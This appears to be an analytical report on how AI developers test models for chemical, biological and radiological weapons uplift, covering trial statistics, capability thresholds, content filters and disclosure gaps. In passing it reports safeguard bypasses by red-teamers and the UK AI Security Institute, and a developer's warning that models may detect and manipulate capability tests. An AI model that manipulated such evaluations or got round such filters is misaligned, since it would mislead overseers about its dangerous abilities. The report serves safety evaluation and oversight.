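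The grading was more careful. At least two technical experts and two specialists in areas such as terrorism and law enforcement scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If two scores differed by 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on an estimate of probability, another expert joined them. Staff removed remarks that would have revealed the model's involvement. Graders might still have recognised a model's style, but they were told not to penalise short bullet points if the necessary steps were there, which should have reduced the advantage of long, fluent text.

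### Results by domain

The table gives the results for each kind of threat. The figures in brackets are the limits based on past attacks.

| Threat | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
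| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological threats, where people who had the model from the start wrote technically better plans. The paper's text doesn't describe a matching gain in revised plans, although the rule requires one. Technical experts gave plans written with the model from scratch a 28% chance of delivery and revised plans 17%, even though the people who revised had more time. It may be harder to improve a poor plan than to start with good advice, but different people were in each group, so the gap may instead reflect differences between them.

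For chemical threats, the model improved the operational scores of existing plans, which cover the non-scientific steps and the risk of being caught, but not the technical scores. The operational gain came close to the material threshold, but the extra four hours could explain part of it. Chemistry had the highest share of expert-level instruction. A model can evidently teach well without improving the plan, perhaps because people can find equally good explanations online or don't use what the model tells them.

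Biological threats caused the least concern. The model gave no material uplift, and both estimates of success were below their limits. But the 10% rule made some kinds of biological uplift impossible to detect. The technical experts gave assisted plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if plans written without the model had no chance, the gain would be 2.6 percentage points, short of the required 10. Their estimate for delivery, 7%, was also too low to meet the requirement. A model could have multiplied either chance several times without triggering the rule on that score. The finding still has some value because scores for accuracy or completeness could have triggered the rule.

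Exceeding the limits based on past attacks isn't evidence of uplift, because the limits apply only to plans written with the model, and plans written with the internet alone might exceed them too. The experts' estimates also fit the historical record poorly. For chemical plans, the technical experts gave mass casualties the same 11% chance as delivery, which implies that nearly every delivery would cause mass casualties. In the database that Gupta and colleagues used to set the limits, 214 past chemical plots led to the use of an agent, and only 11 of those (about 5%) caused 100 or more casualties.

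### What else is known about chemical misuse

The EU Code and California's SB 53 list both chemical and biological weapons, but there is much less evidence about chemical ones. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of them only or mainly about biology. The exception, a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts worked on a mixture of CBRN threats, found no significant uplift, but it is weak evidence about chemistry in particular.

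Developers mostly rely on tests of knowledge instead. For biological weapons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites a trial with people as well as tests of knowledge, refusals and multi-step tasks. But its chemical evaluation is a set of multiple-choice questions, and Beam's developers acknowledge that a higher score doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to help with chemical weapons.

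*ChemGuard-MS* (2026) tested safeguards by asking 22 models about 100 chemicals in a risk group and 200 ordinary ones. The models explicitly refused practical help for 22% of the risky chemicals and 6% of the others, and gave substantive help for 75% and 90%, respectively. Models that usually held back on one kind of request about a chemical often fulfilled another kind, so a developer can't infer from refusals on one test that its safeguards work in general. These rates measure only how models respond, and a person might have found the same information elsewhere.

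Amazon's study, which assigned 137 people to chemical plans, is probably the best available evidence on whether models help non-experts plan chemical attacks. But regulators have no trial of practical chemical work comparable to the laboratory study in biology.

### Twenty tests and a false alarm

Suppose a model makes no difference, and its developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* gives a similar example of 20 genes that have no connection to a disease, of which one, on average, will appear to be connected.

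The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must be significant at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back down to about 5%. *Etymologia* (2015) traces the method to Olive Jean Dunn, although it is named after Carlo Emilio Bonferroni.

Amazon's study needed a correction for multiple tests. If experts graded five stages of a chemical or biological plan, the plan had 29 scores, and 29 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 77% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the scores aren't independent. An accurate plan is usually fairly complete as well. For the same reason, the Bonferroni correction that Gupta and colleagues applied is stricter than necessary.

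Stricter rules make a trial more likely to miss a real effect of the model. A trial may be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a certain effect with a single test at the 5% level. If that test is one of 20 and the developer applies the correction, the chance falls to about 41%. Restoring it to 80% would take almost twice as many participants. Amazon's rule also requires the effect to appear in two comparisons. If each had a 41% chance of detecting it and they were independent, both would detect it about 17% of the time.

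*Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* describes a milder correction, which Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a study flags, so it allows a few. This seems reasonable for a developer screening a model before release, because a false alarm leads to some retesting, while a missed effect reaches customers.

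### A real effect that correction may have hidden

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns an earlier trial, reported in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students researched five tasks. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students.

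OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and found no statistically significant differences after applying the Bonferroni correction to 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks in two groups). OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the correction was unnecessary. He argued that it guards against researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report the one that worked, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He is right that total accuracy was the natural main outcome, but researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can always find a reason for the one that worked. Without a public commitment beforehand, the uncorrected result is better treated as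 a warning than as proof. Marcus himself called for a larger trial with a single preregistered test.

Two of his other arguments are weaker. He points out that the biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score more often on each of the five tasks, and that five coin tosses would all land heads only one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in one group could have produced the whole pattern. He also notes that on one task, four of 25 biologists reached the high score with the model, compared with one of 25 without it. If the model had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would still occur about 17% of the time.

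OpenAI concluded more broadly from its trial that, although most statistical methods aim to prevent false alarms, missing a danger may be far worse when testing dangerous models. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims about AI's effects, 0.5% instead of 5%, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents.

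Each position suits a different decision. A researcher who announces that AI makes people more capable should have strong evidence. A developer who wants to release a model is in effect claiming that it doesn't make people much more dangerous, and the 0.5% threshold would make that claim easier to sustain. Amazon's rule also favors release, because a model passes unless the trial proves uplift. A smaller trial therefore makes a pass more likely, as with the most lenient rule for the hiring tool.

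The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also provide a basis for a better rule. They recommend that researchers name one main outcome in advance, report the size of the effect with an interval, and consider equivalence testing, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. A trial with one main outcome would not need a correction for testing several outcomes, which makes uplift harder to detect.

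### RAND's trial with the models of 2023

Amazon's study is much larger than the first well-known trial of this kind. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested two models from the summer of 2023 for the research organisation RAND. Fifteen teams planned biological attacks over seven weeks, with each person working up to 80 hours. The main comparison was between eight teams with a model and the internet and four with only the internet. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, and plans written with a model averaged 0.22 points lower (P = 0.64).

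The trial's results support a more modest claim than Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities. They imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a rough 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +0.8. Ten percent of the range from 1 to 9 is also 0.8, so the trial could barely exclude a gain that Amazon's rule would call material.

One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet, so their results reflected the safeguards of 2023 as much as the model's knowledge. The mix of people on a team mattered more than access to a model. A team added later, skilled at getting past safeguards, scored highest, but mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully. Two teams that had a model but little experience of biology or language models were among the three lowest scorers.

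Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating either the RAND or the OpenAI trial as conclusive. A later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the first. Brent and McKelvey talked with three models from 2024 and judged that these could already guide a motivated person. Their study had no comparison group and no novices, so it shows what the models could explain but not what a person would gain from it. RAND's 2024 report is now mainly of historical interest.

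### Graded plans and a developer's own test

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so no one will ever check an expert's prediction that a plan has, for example, a 20% chance of success. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and regard it as unavoidable. An attack also takes practical work, which the laboratory trial showed is hard for novices. But a real attacker would have more than ten hours and could correct the plan after each failure.

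It is also becoming harder to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Either would make the two groups more alike and reduce the measured uplift. In Amazon's study, the comparison group used a traditional search engine and staff supervised each session, which probably limited the problem.

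Amazon tested its own model and judged the result by criteria its staff had helped to write. Walsh had pointed out that a company that studies its own product at least appears to have a conflict of interest, but also that independent researchers often can't get unreleased models. Working with Nemesys and using blind graders reduced the risk of bias in the scores, but not in the choice of a 10% threshold or the decision to require uplift in both comparisons. Because Gupta and colleagues don't name the model, outsiders can't repeat the trial.

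To its credit, Amazon published an unfavourable result for its own model and acted on it. Romero-Severson and colleagues had written in 2025 that regulators and designers didn't yet use uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions, but Amazon used this one for something close to that. It added training examples aimed at the radiological weakness and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the repaired model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up testing, but they don't give the retest's scores or number of participants. Those details matter because a rule that requires statistical significance could clear a model that hadn't improved if fewer people took part in the retest.

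## One model, two releases: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Amazon changed its model after a bad test result, whereas Anthropic relies more on limiting who can use a model's full abilities. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. The evidence on whether the model could help someone develop a biological weapon was mixed, and Anthropic had to decide how much of it was reassuring.

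### Two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
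| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's planned response | "ASL-3" protections: filters, access controls, continual testing of safeguards, and security against theft | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, plus advice to policymakers |

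For CB-2, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is sensible because if the comparison were with today's models, each new release could look harmless when the previous one was nearly as capable.

Neither threshold includes a number. One reason may be that biology offers no clear sign of success. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that an AI model can find a software flaw, write the attack code and operate directly on a computer, so its abilities have an immediate effect. SecureBio expects that in biology, policymakers will be unsure even about what should count as dangerous.

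Anthropic's planned response to CB-2 doesn't include withholding the model. Its recommendation for the industry as a whole is stricter, asking developers to make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause such harm. Anthropic says it can't commit to that standard on its own, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The worry is plausible, but every developer can use the same argument. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did.

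Breaking this policy isn't automatically a breach of California's SB 53 either, since Anthropic deals with that law's requirements in a separate compliance framework.

### Ruling a capability out or in

A developer needs good evidence to rule a capability in or out. If a model fails fairly easy questions after serious elicitation, it probably can't guide anyone through harder work. A trial in which novices do far better with the model than without it is good evidence that the model has the capability. Many results support neither conclusion. The pooled estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, was compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in novices' success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

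Testers could easily rule out dangerous biological capabilities until early 2025, when models overtook experts on biology benchmarks. Confirming that a model had such capabilities remained slow, because it usually takes a trial with human participants.

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its system card reports a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This ratio compares plan scores, not chances of success, and it couldn't have exceeded four because a perfect score is only four times 25%. Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had crossed its threshold, but couldn't rule it out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution and designed them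 to block only a very narrow set of topics.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Precaution makes sense here because leaving out filters that were needed could do far more harm than adding filters that weren't. Suppose, using invented figures, that filters cost a developer and its customers $100 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that does $1 trillion in damage. The filters are worth having if the yearly chance of such an attack without them is above 1 in 5,000 ($100 million ÷ $500 billion). No uplift trial is precise enough to show that the chance is lower. But the same arithmetic would justify filters on much weaker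 models, so developers still need tests that can show when a model doesn't need them.

In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from treating each threshold as a yes-or-no question. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shift towards assessing overall risk. This approach suits evidence that is rarely clear-cut, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company broke its own rule.

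### How close earlier models came to CB-2

When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic concluded that it met CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called the second finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Significant help isn't enough to meet CB-2, which requires a model to replace a scarce specialist. This suggests that a model can be quite dangerous without meeting the threshold.

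Anthropic had also revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, less than three weeks before the release, "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well be better, but a company that rewrites a threshold just before judging a model against it should give outsiders a careful explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change.

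In September Anthropic again found that its new model, Mythos 5.1, met CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of threat even though Mythos 5 met only the first threshold. The post proposes keeping both thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles for an attacker. This would help outsiders follow decisions that now depend on phrases such as "much less clear", but it would also give developers more thresholds that they could later change.

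### The evidence on Mythos 5.2

Much of the published evidence on CB-2 for the November model comes from an exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two stand-in scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card.

| Result | Points towards | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model | Strong help | Their own opinion |
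| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 | Strong and growing help | An estimate of work that nobody did |
| No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Weak help | Depends on how strict the graders are |
| The model cited barely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were | Weak help | Better tools or a skilled user might correct this |

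Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made people about 7.5 times as fast. If the teams using Opus 5.5 also had 16 hours, the estimated speedup for them was about 4.2 times. Such estimates deserve some suspicion, because participants without models in the laboratory trial grew more convinced over time that models would have helped them, and the results gave little support for that belief.

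Speed matters less than quality for CB-2, because a team that quickly produces an unworkable plan still needs the specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees. But he objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed that conclusion, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

A comparison group would help with this. Anthropic could give the same scenarios to teams that include a world-leading specialist and have only 2023 models. A score of 3 out of 10 would be reassuring if those teams' reports scored 8, but alarming if they scored 4.

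The teams also reported significant problems with the product and its tools that the model may not have caused. A real attacker with months to work could fix many of these, so the exercise may have understated what the model can do. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which would make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

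### What happens to a flagged question

When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a biology question, most Claude applications have the older Claude Opus 5 answer it instead of refusing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. But Anthropic considers Opus 5 capable of CB-1 help too, so keeping that help from novices still depends on Opus 5's own filters. The main benefit of the switch is probably that it keeps the newer model's extra ability from experts who haven't applied for access.

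According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, Anthropic at first switched some users to a weaker model without telling them, but reversed this after complaints. Silent switching would also mislead outside testers, who could record the older model's answers as Fable's.

Filters burden ordinary scientists because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose 10 of every million biology questions come from someone planning harm, and a filter catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 harmless questions to catch nine dangerous ones.

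Anthropic evidently decided that its own filter blocked too much. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In the example, a cut of that size would leave about 1,500 false alarms. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the looser filter misses dangerous questions more often, which a safety reviewer would also want to know.

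The remaining safeguards seem to reduce Fable 5.2's performance only slightly in some kinds of research. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. For protein design, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, 85.1%, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, so a drug researcher can't tell how useful Fable would be.

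### Who may use Mythos

Life scientists and security teams apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. This seems better than loosening the filters for everyone, because a vaccine researcher may need answers that someone else could use to cause harm. But checking that an organisation is legitimate is easier than checking everyone who works there, and one employee with bad intentions would be enough to cause that harm.

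Anthropic therefore also monitors use, and by default it keeps Fable and Mythos users' data for 30 days to do so. Some customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data can continue under it for now. Anthropic is building a system that would run the monitoring on data the customer stores. Until that system is ready, Anthropic will presumably find it harder to notice misuse that these customers' staff spread over many conversations.

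The US government has also influenced who gets the model. According to Anthropic's product page, Mythos 5 was temporarily unavailable, and the company restored access for some US organisations after the government approved this and export controls were lifted. The June executive order gives officials no power to delay a release, but export controls evidently gave them some influence over this one.

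### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test measures how often the filters miss dangerous requests, how often they block harmless ones, and how much work it takes to get past them. Developers can measure the first two automatically with large sets of sample requests, but the third requires people who try hard to break the filters. Anthropic uses its own red team and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. It also looks for attempted misuse among real users. It has promised that its filters will stay at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on written rules about what to allow.

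For Fable 5, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal bypass, meaning one that works on almost any request (*Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Ten people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. If testers find bypasses at a steady average rate, then finding none in 1,000 hours shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average is no higher than about one per 330 hours. An organised group could put in 330 hours in about a week. The estimate also assumes that attackers are no better than the testers.

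The UK's AI Security Institute did get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Five Things*, which cites the system card. This may not contradict Anthropic's claim, since the bypass may have worked only on certain requests, and it may have concerned cybersecurity rather than biology. But it does show why a developer should report who tested the filters and how skilled they were, as well as how many hours they spent.

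A filter doesn't have to last forever if the developer can repair it quickly. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls or through cloud partners, so it can update a filter after someone reports a weakness. The time needed for a repair may therefore matter as much as the time the first bypass took, and developers could publish repair times without helping an attacker.

### OpenAI's method for GPT-6.2 Astra

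The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model has High capability if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a dangerous agent by itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

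OpenAI's higher threshold takes effect earlier in a model's development than Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's framework, High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. In August, for example, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra after the model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's planned response to CB-2 mostly concerns how the model is used.

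The two companies also test for somewhat different dangers. The simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra that Turner describes fits the part of OpenAI's definition about laboratory equipment, and other testers could repeat it cheaply on each new model. Anthropic's team exercise more closely matches the danger of a model helping a group of experts, but it is slower, and its results depend on a few graders.

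OpenAI has also used outside testers in biology. SecureBio tested an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) cite that test as evidence that AI models can outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

### What a reader needs to check the claim

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists what a developer should disclose about each test: which threat it relates to, what result would rule the capability in or out, how the testers elicited and graded the answers, how people scored on the same task, and how the developer reached its conclusion. Even with a full account, outsiders may not be able to repeat a test that used a private model or secret questions, but they could judge whether the conclusion follows.

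*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, found several gaps in Anthropic's September report. It agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But Anthropic's finding depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Replacing one of those three could change the average a great deal.

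The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation. In one computational biology task, human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that those tokens cost $50 and that comparable researchers earn $150 to $250 an hour. By those figures the human effort cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much, though the reviewers' own estimate of the gap is 2 to 10 times. It may be more telling to compare the model's budget with that of the attacker in Anthropic's definition of CB-2, who has millions of dollars and would spend more than $50. Anthropic could address this by publishing how the score changes as the model gets more computing power.

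| What a reader needs | What reviewers found missing |
|---|---|
| The score that would have changed the decision | Not clear for Mythos 5.2, according to Mowshowitz |
| Why the testers' effort was enough | No justification of the computing limit for Mythos 5.1 |
| Enough qualified graders | Possibly fewer than ten experts for Mythos 5.1 |
| A test that keeps up with new models | No new automated test for CB-2 between late May and the review of Mythos 5.1 |
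| An outside check | None disclosed for chemical and biological risk before the release of Mythos 5.1 |

The reviewers considered the lack of an outside check on biological risks highly concerning, partly because Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy. Biology seems a strange exception, because so much of the evidence on it is a matter of opinion.

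### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A list of the questions a model answered well could show an attacker which tasks to give it, and a detailed account of a failed safeguard could show others how to repeat the failure. Published questions can also end up in training data.

Most of what the reviewers asked for isn't hazardous, however. Knowing the number of graders, the computing budget, the width of an interval or the score that would have triggered CB-2 doesn't enable anyone to make a weapon. The strongest objection to publishing that score is that a developer might train or test its model to stay just below it. Keeping the score private doesn't prevent this, because the developer already knows it.

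Some questions do require access to hazardous material. To judge whether a stand-in scenario resembles the real task, a reviewer has to see the scenario and know a good deal about weapons. A few vetted people should do this work, with permission to read everything and publish only their conclusions. The EU's AI Office and Illinois's future auditors will have some of this access by law. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 recommend the same kind of assessment for every major release, with access to all the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions.

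Lack of time may be a bigger obstacle to review than secrecy. Anthropic released versions of this model in June, September and November. A reviewer who needs several weeks would have to start with an unfinished version, as outside testers already do for other risks, and then check that the final version wasn't much more capable.
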